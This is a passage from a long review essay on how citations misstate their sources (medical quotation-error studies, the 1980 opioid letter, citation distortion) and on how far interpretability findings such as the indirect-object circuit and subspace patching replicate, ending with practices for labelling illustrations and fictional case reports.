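Knowledge Atlas also infers from the 25 percent that attribution graphs suit exploration but not analyzing prompts in bulk. This was reasonable when people had to study each graph by hand. Patel and colleagues have since annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text automatically and used a language model to select the ones worth studying by hand. A low share of useful graphs matters less with such a filter, provided that it finds the useful ones.

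## How often citations misstate their sources

The retellings of the wolf and husky experiment show that citations can misstate their sources, but not how often, because nobody has a reason to write about an accurate retelling. Jergas and Baethge (2015) faced the same problem in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, which combined studies of citation errors in medicine. Three research teams had each checked the citations of a single article, and they found problems in about 60 percent, 51 percent and 12 percent of them. Jergas and Baethge left all three results out of their main estimate because the teams may have chosen those articles after noticing that people misquoted them.

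A source may overstate its own evidence, as when its introduction leaves out a condition that its results section mentions. A later author may misreport the source, or may copy someone else's citation, along with any mistake in it, without opening the source. Researchers can detect overstatement by comparing a paper's wording with its methods, and misreporting by comparing the citing paper with its source. Copying is harder to detect, because an accurate copy looks the same as a citation by someone who read the source.

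### Error rates in medicine

Medical researchers have checked citations against their sources since the 1980s. They call it a "quotation error" when a source does not support what an author attributes to it, with or without quotation marks. In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim at all. For example, some authors wrote that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error doesn't change the main point. One author wrote of "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another paper.

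Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, updated the 2015 estimate.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 28 | 46 |
| Sample | 7,321 references | 32,074 quotations |
| All errors (%) | 25.4 | 16.9 |
| Major errors (%) | 11.9 | 8.0 |
| Minor errors (%) | 11.5 | 7.8 |

The newer error rate is lower than the 2015 figures because errors were counted differently, not because authors became more careful. Most of the 2015 figures are the number of errors divided by the number of works in the reference list. But an article cites each work about 1.56 times on average, and each citation can be wrong. Suppose an article cites 100 references 156 times and makes 25 errors (the numbers are invented, except for the ratio of citations to references). That is 25 errors per 100 references, but only 16 percent of the citations are wrong.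 When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate per citation for the 28 older studies, it was 17.0 percent, almost the same as the new one. They found no trend over four decades.

In *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) calculated a quotation error rate of 14.5 percent for original research articles. He also pointed out that earlier studies had often reported errors per reference as if they were a percentage of quotations.

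The corrected figure is also approximate. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations for 22 of the studies, and the error rate in those was 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent in the others. One likely reason is that some researchers stopped counting after the first error in each reference, so dividing by the number of quotations would make the rate too low. Results also vary so much that a new study could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. Prestigious journals had only slightly lower error rates than others.

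These studies may miss small changes that matter in interpretability writing, such as a dropped "may". Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that subtle differences in meaning are hard to classify as simply correct or incorrect. In one study that measured raters' agreement on minor errors separately, it was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A study of psychology journals by Cobb and colleagues did count missing nuances. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) reports that the study examined 3,347 claims and found that about 19 percent either left out a crucial nuance or entirely misrepresented the earlier research.

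### Whether errors pass from one citation to the next

The best-known evidence that authors copy citations comes from misprints. If many papers give the same wrong page number for a source, their authors probably copied it from one another, because people who typed the reference independently would make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe a 1983 study by Broadus in which 23 percent of the papers citing a well-known sociology work repeated the same error in a title. They also cite Simkin and Roychowdhury, who used a model of how misprints spread in physics to estimate that authors copy 70 to 90 percent of their citations from other reference lists. Someone can read a paper and still copy its details from another list, so this estimate doesn't show that 70 to 90 percent of authors skipped the reading.

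Chen and colleagues looked for copying in the content of citations. They collected 13 million sentences that report a finding from a single source, and used a language model trained on scientific claims to compare each sentence with the results and conclusions in the source. The model gives a score from 1, for completely different claims, to 5, for identical ones. An author rarely indicates which sentence of the source a citation refers to, so Chen and colleagues used the best match:

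fidelity = the highest score between the citing sentence and any sentence *s* in the source

Most scores were around 3.5. They were higher when authors cited their own work, recent work, work in their own field or free-to-read papers, as one would expect if people cite familiar sources more accurately.

To test whether errors pass down a chain of citations, Chen and colleagues found about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim from the same source. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but only one also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had cited the source. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, and their scores tended to be lower when the intermediary's score was low.

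Chen and colleagues call this the "telephone effect", after the game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. But 0.06 is a very small difference on a scale from 1 to 5. The link with the intermediary's score is also weak evidence of copying, since some findings are hard to summarise and several authors could summarise the same one badly without reading one another. Nobody knows whether the authors who cited an intermediary relied on it.

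The score may also miss the kind of change that matters here. Chen and colleagues give an example of high fidelity, scored at 4.147. The source reported that exposing a fetus to music and its mother's speech "is associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours. The citing authors wrote that such exposure "might prevent" traits of autism. They kept a hedge but turned a correlation into a possible cause. Chen and colleagues caution that the scores do not directly measure miscitation.

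### How a hypothesis about a muscle disease became a fact

An average over thousands of papers can hide the few claims that change a lot as they are cited. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced one such claim through the literature on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. Greenberg searched PubMed for English-language papers that addressed this belief, up to October 2007, and found 242, with 675 citations to one another on the subject.

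Four frequently cited papers, all from one laboratory, reported experimental data supporting the claim, while six others reported data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to the experimental papers. The same laboratory also produced two of the six critical papers, and it hardly cited those either.

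Reviews then spread the claim without adding data. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another. He counted 220,553 supportive paths, and 95 percent of them ran through four reviews by one research group. That total exaggerates the support because paths multiply. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, those 14 citations create 40 two-step paths. The 220,553 paths come from only 636 supportive citations, though these still far outnumber the 21 critical ones.

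Some authors also misstated the results they cited. In one experiment, three of five patients had no β amyloid in their muscle fibres, and the other two had it in only a few fibres. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the claim.

One laboratory suggested that the deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" of the disease. Other authors cited that paper but dropped the "may", stating that the deposits come before the damage to the fibres. Greenberg calls turning a hypothesis into a fact by citing it "citation transmutation". In total, 27 papers stated that β amyloid accumulates first, some as a hypothesis and some as a fact. Nine of the 37 citations they gave for this claim led to papers that contained nothing about timing. Greenberg also found bias or invented support in eight of the nine successful grant applications he obtained, so the claim was also helping researchers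 get money to study it.

Greenberg then tested how much the neglect of contrary evidence mattered. He simulated a change to the network so that every paper citing support for the claim also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. In the altered network, five of the six neglected papers ranked among the authorities, by a measure similar to those search engines use to rank web pages.

He did not test whether the claim is true, and he chose it because it mattered to patients, not at random. His network is therefore good evidence that citation alone can make a claim look established, but it does not show how often this happens. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in surgery to remove tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. In a network built from 51 follow-up studies, a paper questioning the operation received only two citations.

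### A letter about hospital patients

In January 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the records of 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it, or about one patient in 3,000. They concluded that addiction was rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction". The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", left out both the hospital setting and the patients' histories, so it was too broad even before anyone cited the letter.

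In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) examined all 608 articles they could find that had cited the 1980 letter. Eleven other letters from the same period had a median of 11 citations. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72 percent) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. This isn't a rate of misquotation, because that claim is very close to the letter's title. A more telling figure is the 491 articles (81 percent) that did not mention that the patients were in hospital, so readers could easily apply the result to people taking opioids at home for years. Some articles went much further. CBS News quotes one claim that pain patients with no history of abuse are "literally at no risk for addiction".

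Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. The timing fits, since citations more than doubled in 1996, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, shortly after the opioid OxyContin came onto the market. But Leung and colleagues did not measure how the citations affected prescribing. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* attributes to them the stronger claim that inaccurate accounts of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing for chronic pain, though it later quotes their more careful sentence.

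### How a survey of focus groups became a recommendation

A citation can also present a description of past practice as a recommendation. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2011 survey of 220 papers that used focus groups. The number of groups per paper ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5, and the papers often reported their sample sizes poorly. Later researchers who had held three focus groups cited the survey and called three "a number recommended in recently published studies".

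The researchers who ran the survey objected, "In no part of our study did we recommend specific sample sizes." They checked 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7 percent had presented its description of what researchers do as advice on what to do. Like the articles that Jergas and Baethge excluded, this is a single source whose misuse had already attracted attention. But it suggests that some numbers spread because researchers have to justify their sample sizes, and a published number looks like a better reason than a lack of time. Rudin's citation of Miller for a limit of 7±2 similarly makes a sensible preference for short models look like a psychological law.

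### What interpretability papers claim for their own evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of interpretability papers with what the papers' methods can show, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal evidence. The table applies these levels to a language model that refuses some requests.

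| Level | What the evidence shows | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Certain activations predict whether the model refuses | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often it refuses | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | On one particular prompt, the model would have refused if the activations had been different | "encodes", "stores", "the circuit" |

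Causal tracing, for example, belongs to level 2. If researchers use it and then write that a layer "stores" a fact, their claim is one level above what their evidence supports.

The sample contained 186 claims from 50 papers, mostly from major machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2021 and 2026. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5 percent were worded more strongly than their method supported, usually by one level. The rate was 53 percent both in abstracts and elsewhere. It averaged 64 percent in papers about circuits and 35 percent in applied papers, although there were only seven applied papers.

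Joshi and colleagues call this a pilot study, and it has several limits. They did not choose the papers at random. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted the claims and assigned the levels. When seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, classified the claims again, their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate, at 0.56, where 1 is perfect. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections to 16 percent of them, mostly to the record of where in the paper the claim appeared.

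The rate also depends on what researchers mean by certain words. Many use "encodes" to mean only that they can read something off the activations, which is a level 1 claim, and "the circuit" may just mean the circuit they found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting the 12 claims that exceeded their evidence only because of such conventions, the rate fell to 47 percent. They also scored "may encode" the same as "encodes", though they noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap. They ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

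Mosbach and colleagues (2024) analyzed what later papers take from interpretability research. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which Mosbach co-wrote, the analysis found that most citations of interpretability papers did not credit them with any change to a model's training, architecture or evaluation, and that the papers mainly influenced ideas. This may make misreporting harder to notice. A programmer who reuses a method will find out if it doesn't work as described, but an author who borrows an idea for an introduction can misstate it without seeing any sign of the error.

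Joshi and colleagues compared papers with their own methods, and Mosbach and colleagues studied what citations were for, so neither measured the rate of citation error in interpretability. The average rate in medicine would be a poor substitute because rates vary so widely even within that field.

### Language models as writers and checkers of citations

Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate, based on citations from 1984 to 2022, may be among the last that AI has barely affected. They write that AI may both cause errors and help to find them, and that its effect is impossible to predict for now. Some of the errors are already visible. Liu and colleagues cite a count by Sakai and colleagues, who found nearly 300 papers at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 with at least one reference to a work that does not exist. Software can find these errors by looking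 up the references. It is harder to detect when a person or an AI cites a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support.

Liu and colleagues built a dataset called VeriCite to test whether language models can check citations against their sources. It pairs 1,453 citing sentences with the passages that should support them. About 65 percent of the sentences are wrong, but researchers made many of these by altering accurate sentences and took others from an earlier collection of distorted citations. The 65 percent therefore doesn't measure how often real papers misstate their sources. For that rate, Liu and colleagues rely on the 25.4 percent figure from 2015, without mentioning the 2025 recount.

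They tested how well eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, could tell correct citations from incorrect ones. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every case of a category and raises no false alarms. Averaged over the two categories, every model scored at least 0.89, and the best scored 0.97. But the same paper gives scores of only 0.78 to 0.86 for recognising correct citations. These figures conflict, because a model that scored 0.86 on correct citations could average at most 0.93, even with a perfect score on incorrect ones. If the lower figures are right, the models probably misjudged about 10 to 15 percent of the sentences.

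That could still be useful, but a checker would raise more false alarms on real papers, where most citations are correct. Suppose a model correctly judges 90 percent of both accurate and inaccurate citations. Among 1,000 citations with 170 mistakes, about the rate found in medicine, it would flag 153 of the mistakes and 83 citations with nothing wrong. An editor would have to check all 236 to find the mistakes. The models in the test were also given the relevant passage, whereas an editor's tool would first have to find it in the source.

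The models did much worse when they had to name the type of error. The best average score was 0.60, and scores for over-generalisation were between 0.28 and 0.53. Over-generalisation includes extending a finding about Twitter to all social media, or leaving out "in small models". No category is specifically for leaving out "may", so a sentence with that error would probably have to go under "Other", where almost every model scored close to zero.

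## How far interpretability results have been replicated

A *replication* is a repeat of a study, with the same or new data and models, to see whether the result holds. Researchers can rerun the original code, repeat the study on another model, or test the conclusion by another method. Replication is needed to test whether a source is right, because checking a citation against it shows only whether an author reported it correctly.

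Rerunning the code takes the least work of these checks, and it catches numbers that nobody can reproduce. It would not have exposed the problems with the ten thousand vectors or the king and queen result, because an unchanged program gives the same misleading result. Linzen had to change the procedure to see how much the king and queen result depended on it.

Repeating a study on another model tests whether a claim has become too broad. For example, one small transformer uses waves to add numbers on a clock face. On a clock with *n* hours, cos(2π(a + b − c)/n) reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct sum of *a* and *b*. A network can compute this from separate waves for *a* and *b*, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Anyone can check on paper that this method gives correct sums, but finding out whether a second network uses it requires looking inside that network.

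DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability can't be replicated because it is notional and names no dataset or procedure. When Herm and colleagues measured both properties and got a different picture, theirs was a new measurement, not a failed replication. Anyone who tried to replicate the chart would have discovered that it was notional when they looked up the method, but people who cite it to motivate their work have little reason to try. A staged demonstration is easier to misread because repeating it can succeed, as van Busschbach's repeat with wolves in snow partly did, but a successful repeat still only shows a fault that was planted deliberately.

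Researchers have re-tested several prominent interpretability results. They mostly chose results that were famous or that they doubted, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of the field's findings would replicate.

### The circuit for indirect objects

A *circuit* is a set of components inside a model that researchers claim carries out a particular task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In 99.3 percent of 100,000 cases, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

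Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. It works in three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before and record where.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues used the model's logits, the scores it gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. In the full model, the logit for "Mary" was on average 3.56 higher than for "John". They then removed every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The difference fell to 3.10, so the circuit's *faithfulness*, the percentage of the original difference that remained, was 87 percent.

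The same paper reports a second 87 percent figure, which is evidence that the circuit is incomplete. If the circuit were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model would have about the same effect on both. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads for which this failed, and in the worst case the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. They also found that a simpler circuit, without several of the heads, was about as faithful as the full circuit. They wrote that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests", which is left out when only the faithfulness score is quoted.

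"Interpretability in the Wild" also uses the circuit to make a prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 percent to 23 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. This is good evidence for the first step, detecting the repeated name, although the paper acknowledges that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit. A brief look at the larger GPT-2 medium was less encouraging. A small number of heads again influenced the answer directly, but not all of them attended to the names.

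Even the model's accuracy on this task is easy to misreport. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for GPT-2 small and describes this as within the expected range. Different scoring, rather than a failed replication, may explain the gap from the original study's 99.3 percent. A model can rate "Mary" above "John" and still rate a third word above both, so its accuracy depends on whether the right name has to outrank only the other name or every other word. In the original study, the right name got an average probability of only 49 percent.

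AI agents could reduce the work of replication, but an agent that seems to rediscover a published result may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 correctly describes the main parts of a published circuit but credits the work to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

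### How the score depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit the same and varied how they removed the rest of the model. Seven earlier studies had each used a different procedure.

| Change to the original test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Remove connections between components instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
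| Insert activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower, though significantly so only for whole components |
| Remove components at every token position | Lower |
| Take the average over more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

The last change can make a large difference to the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2 (invented numbers). Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 percent if the averages are compared. If a percentage is calculated for each sentence first, the results are 75 and 200, which average 137.5.

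Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, so removing connections is arguably the fairest test of it. The median score on that test was well over 100 percent, so the circuit alone typically favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and although the circuit matches the model on average, it does not match it on many individual sentences. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name and the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

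Miller and colleagues then tested tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms, so that there was a correct circuit to find. In one of these models, a connection carries only information about each token's position. If researchers replace its activations with zeros, the model loses that information and fails, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. If they use activations from another input instead, the position information stays the same, so the connection seems unnecessary. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on these models. All three found the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to find the circuit as to define the correct answer.

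The 87 percent is therefore a real measurement, but it depends on both the circuit and the procedure used to measure it, so it is not the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit explains. Rerunning the original code could not have revealed this, because the code contains only one procedure.

### The dispute over subspace patching

In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on one input and insert activations that they recorded from another. *Subspace patching* is more selective, and in its simplest form it changes the activations only along one direction *v* of length 1:

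new activations = old activations + (p′ − p)v

Here *p* and *p′* measure how far the old and the recorded activations extend along *v*. If the model then behaves as though a feature of the input had changed, this suggests, but does not prove, that *v* represents that feature.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a toy network to show how this can go wrong. Given an input *x*, the network computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The output is always *x*, and it comes entirely from the third number, because the first is not connected to the output and the second is always 0.

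Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5, along the direction halfway between the first and second hidden numbers. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as an input of 5 would give, although neither of the changed numbers carries the signal when the network runs normally.

They found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used an algorithm to search for a direction that represents whether the repeated name came first or second. They ran the search both in an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

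| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction inside an MLP removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, even though patching the whole MLP had no useful effect. They call this an interpretability illusion. They accept the direction in the residual stream as genuine, partly because it lies where the earlier circuit analysis predicted. They also suggest that the illusion explains why editing a fact can work in layers where tracing doesn't find the fact.

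Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, repeated the search with the same model and sentence generator. The directions they found changed 70 percent of answers in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, about the same as before, but the two teams still disagreed about how to interpret the results.

Wu and colleagues regard 4 percent as a failure to find anything. They object that the logit measure can make a trivial change look large, since moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50 percent. They are right about the measure, but GPT-2 usually favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7 percent lowers those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is not trivial. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with an effect of this size could together change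 the model's answer.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion would reject a good direction. In the toy network, they take the direction that carries the signal and remove the part that can't affect the output. They calculate that the patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5, but they don't rescale the remaining vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires. Once rescaled, it gives 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, so the test still can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the toy network's distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial and only there for exposition, so neither team can use it to settle the question about GPT-2.

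The most useful replication in this exchange got less attention than the word "illusion". Wang and colleagues had identified heads 6 and 10 in layer 8 as carrying information about name position. Wu and colleagues used a different method and found that leaving out these two heads did the most damage, which independently supports part of the circuit. But the two heads alone recovered less than 20 percent, so the information seems to be spread over more heads than the original account suggests.

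### Networks that have learned nothing

Repeating a study on many trained models doesn't help if the method gives plausible answers for any network at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

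The equivalent control in interpretability is to replace a network's parameters with random ones and run the same analysis. If *B* random networks provide the comparison, the p-value is

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A test against 100 random networks can give a p-value no lower than about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this kind of test to *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on random versions of BERT. A random network still gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations, so a probe can learn which patterns go with words like "awful".

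Other results held up only partly against the random networks. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the random networks only in its middle layers. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places partly from the word vectors alone, before any layer had processed them. By the end of the network, probes did significantly better with trained layers than with random ones. The model seems to have learned something about geography, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

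Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used random transformers as a control for sparse autoencoder results. They had a language model describe dictionary entries and then tested whether it could use each description to recognise text that activated the entry. In many settings, entries from random transformers scored about as well as entries from trained ones.

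The title of Heap and colleagues' paper leaves out the qualifier "in many settings". In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Entries from random transformers mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained transformers responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The descriptions of the simple entries may be accurate. The paper shows that a high score is not evidence of a learned concept, but it does not show that sparse autoencoders find nothing real.

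In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and edited the model's behaviour about equally well. One version was not very random, though, because its directions could turn up to 37 degrees from where they started.

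Autoencoders have also been tested on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, one common type accounted for about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the features, while another type recovered 99.9 percent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the better type recovered 43 percent and the other three types only 7 to 9 percent. A good approximation of the activations is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, but the autoencoder's design greatly affects how many it recovers.

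### Shapes that random concepts also form

The same question arose over *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which won first prize at a 2024 interpretability workshop. The paper reported that related concepts in the language model Gemma form regular shapes. For example, it reported that the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". It also reported that categories of animal form the corners of a *simplex*, a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions.

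Critics ran the published code on other words. Joy and sadness came out roughly perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random words also formed simplices, as did animal categories when the critics replaced the model's word vectors with random ones. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about 0.02. The method also rescales the space, which pushes vectors closer to perpendicular.

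The researchers agreed that they had used too few baselines and added several in a new version of the paper. For one baseline, they shuffled the word vectors so that the categories no longer meant anything, and the perpendicular pattern remained. They traced this to the overlap between groups, since every word in the "mammal" group is also in the "animal" group. When they estimated the directions for the two groups from separate sets of words, the pattern disappeared for shuffled vectors but not for real ones.

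This is good evidence that the perpendicular pattern in hierarchies is not just an effect of high dimensions, and the original plots could not have provided it. The simplices are less convincing. The authors replied that their contribution was a way to give concept vectors a meaningful length, from which the shapes follow, but a plot of a simplex is weak evidence if random categories also produce one.

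### When a failed replication is overstated

Researchers can also exaggerate a negative result. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse a method that predicts a word's properties, such as having fur, from its vector in BERT. They shuffled the properties to make them meaningless and wrote that the method still "reached nearly the same scores". But in their table, the method scores 0.25 with the real properties and 0.10 with the shuffled ones on one dataset, and 0.74 and 0.30 on another.

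Abdelhalim and colleagues may have meant that each score was close to the highest the method could reach on that data. On the first dataset, the highest possible score was 0.27 for real properties and 0.13 for shuffled ones. Another of their controls gives stronger evidence against the method. They replaced only the properties that say what kind of thing a word refers to, such as that a dog is an animal, with random alternatives, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This gives them good reason to doubt that a high score reflects knowledge of categories, but the shuffled scores are less than half the real ones.

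## How other sciences and interpretability researchers label illustrations

An author can mark a number as invented in two words, while replicating an interpretability result can take months. Astronomers have rules for labelling images that did not come from a telescope, and a Canadian medical journal recently had to add a label to 138 articles it had already published. Interpretability researchers also use labels, but most of these show how finished the work is or whether anyone has reviewed it, not whether its numbers were measured.

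### Artist's impressions

The European Southern Observatory (ESO) employs illustrators to draw objects that telescopes cannot show clearly. In ESO's *Illustrating the cosmos* (2019), one of them, Luis Calçada, explains that they start from measurements. An object's temperature, for example, determines the wavelengths it gives off, which helps them choose its colours. They guess the rest. Viewers can tell from the usual label, "artist's impression", that the picture is not a photograph, but they can't tell which parts are guesses.

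Anyone can use ESO's pictures for free under the conditions in ESO's *Usage of images, videos, music and web texts*. Users must show the full credit clearly and may not change its wording, and newspapers may not shorten it. On YouTube, a credit in the text description is not enough, because viewers have to open the description to see it and can't see it at all when the video is embedded on another site.

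These sensible rules keep a picture's credit attached to it, but they don't protect its caption. ESO's *Artist's impression of the interstellar asteroid `Oumuamua* (2017) is labelled an artist's impression in its title and caption, but its credit is just "ESO/M. Kornmesser". ESO lets people edit or cut its captions, so a newspaper could follow every rule and still print the picture with nothing to show that it is a drawing. The credit for NASA's *1I/'Oumuamua (Illustration)* (2022) is better because it begins with the word "Artwork", so anyone who copies it in full also copies the label.

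ESO sometimes omits the label. *Illustrating the cosmos* includes a picture of hot material around the black hole in the galaxy M87, credited to the illustrator Martin Kornmesser. The caption mentions that the Event Horizon Telescope imaged this black hole, but not that the picture is a drawing, so a reader could easily take it for the telescope's image. Calçada feels lucky that some of his pictures "go down as the recorded image" of a phenomenon, and Kornmesser's drawing of the Solar System became the main image on its Wikipedia page.

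Even a label that stays with a picture doesn't qualify the sentences around it. ESO's caption describes 'Oumuamua, the first known visitor from outside the Solar System, as an object that "seems to be" highly elongated. Discover's *First known interstellar object looks pretty weird* kept the words "artist's impression" under the same picture, but added that the asteroid is "around ten times as long as it is wide", a ratio that came from a research article, not the artist. Still, NASA's later caption says that the object's complex rotation made its exact shape hard to determine and that there are many models of what it could look like.

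Astronomers have also tried putting the label inside the image file. Hurt, Christensen and Gauthier (2008) drafted a set of tags for this in *Astronomy Visualization Metadata (AVM) Standard for the Virtual Astronomy Multimedia Project (VAMP)*. According to Research Data Alliance's *AVM (Astronomy Visualization Metadata)*, people can embed the tags in formats such as JPEG and PNG. RubyDoc.info's *Module*, which documents software that uses the standard, lists seven image types, including "Observation", "Artwork", "Simulation" and "Chart". A search engine can use these tags to separate drawings from observations, but people looking at the picture don't see them, and a screenshot doesn't keep them.

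The astronomers' categories would not help much with a chart like DARPA's, because "chart" covers plots of both real and invented data. Wikipedia's guideline *Artist's impressions of astronomical objects* excludes diagrams that do not depict an object's visual features. A chart with invented points therefore needs its own label.

### The journal with 138 articles about invented patients

*Paediatrics & Child Health*, the journal of the Canadian Paediatric Society, began publishing a series of short teaching articles in 2000. They usually opened with a patient's case, followed by "learning points" that included statistics from a national programme that monitors rare childhood diseases. Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published* (2026) reported that the journal corrected 138 of these articles in February 2026 to add that the cases were fictional.

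The Canadian Paediatric Society apologised on 6 March in *Separating fact from fiction* (2026). It explained that it had asked contributors to make up cases for teaching, and that everyone involved had failed to tell readers the cases were fictional. The journal's editor, Joan Robinson, said the cases were invented to protect patients' confidentiality.

The journal labelled the cases as fictional for some of this time, but only in some versions of its instructions to authors, which doctors reading the cases were unlikely to see. Medical Brief's *Journal admits case reports published for 25 years are fiction*, which republishes much of Retraction Watch's report, traces these instructions. Those from 2010 do not mention fiction. A set from 2015 asks for a vignette that describes "a fictional case", but the main guidelines still called it "a short clinical example" the September before the corrections.

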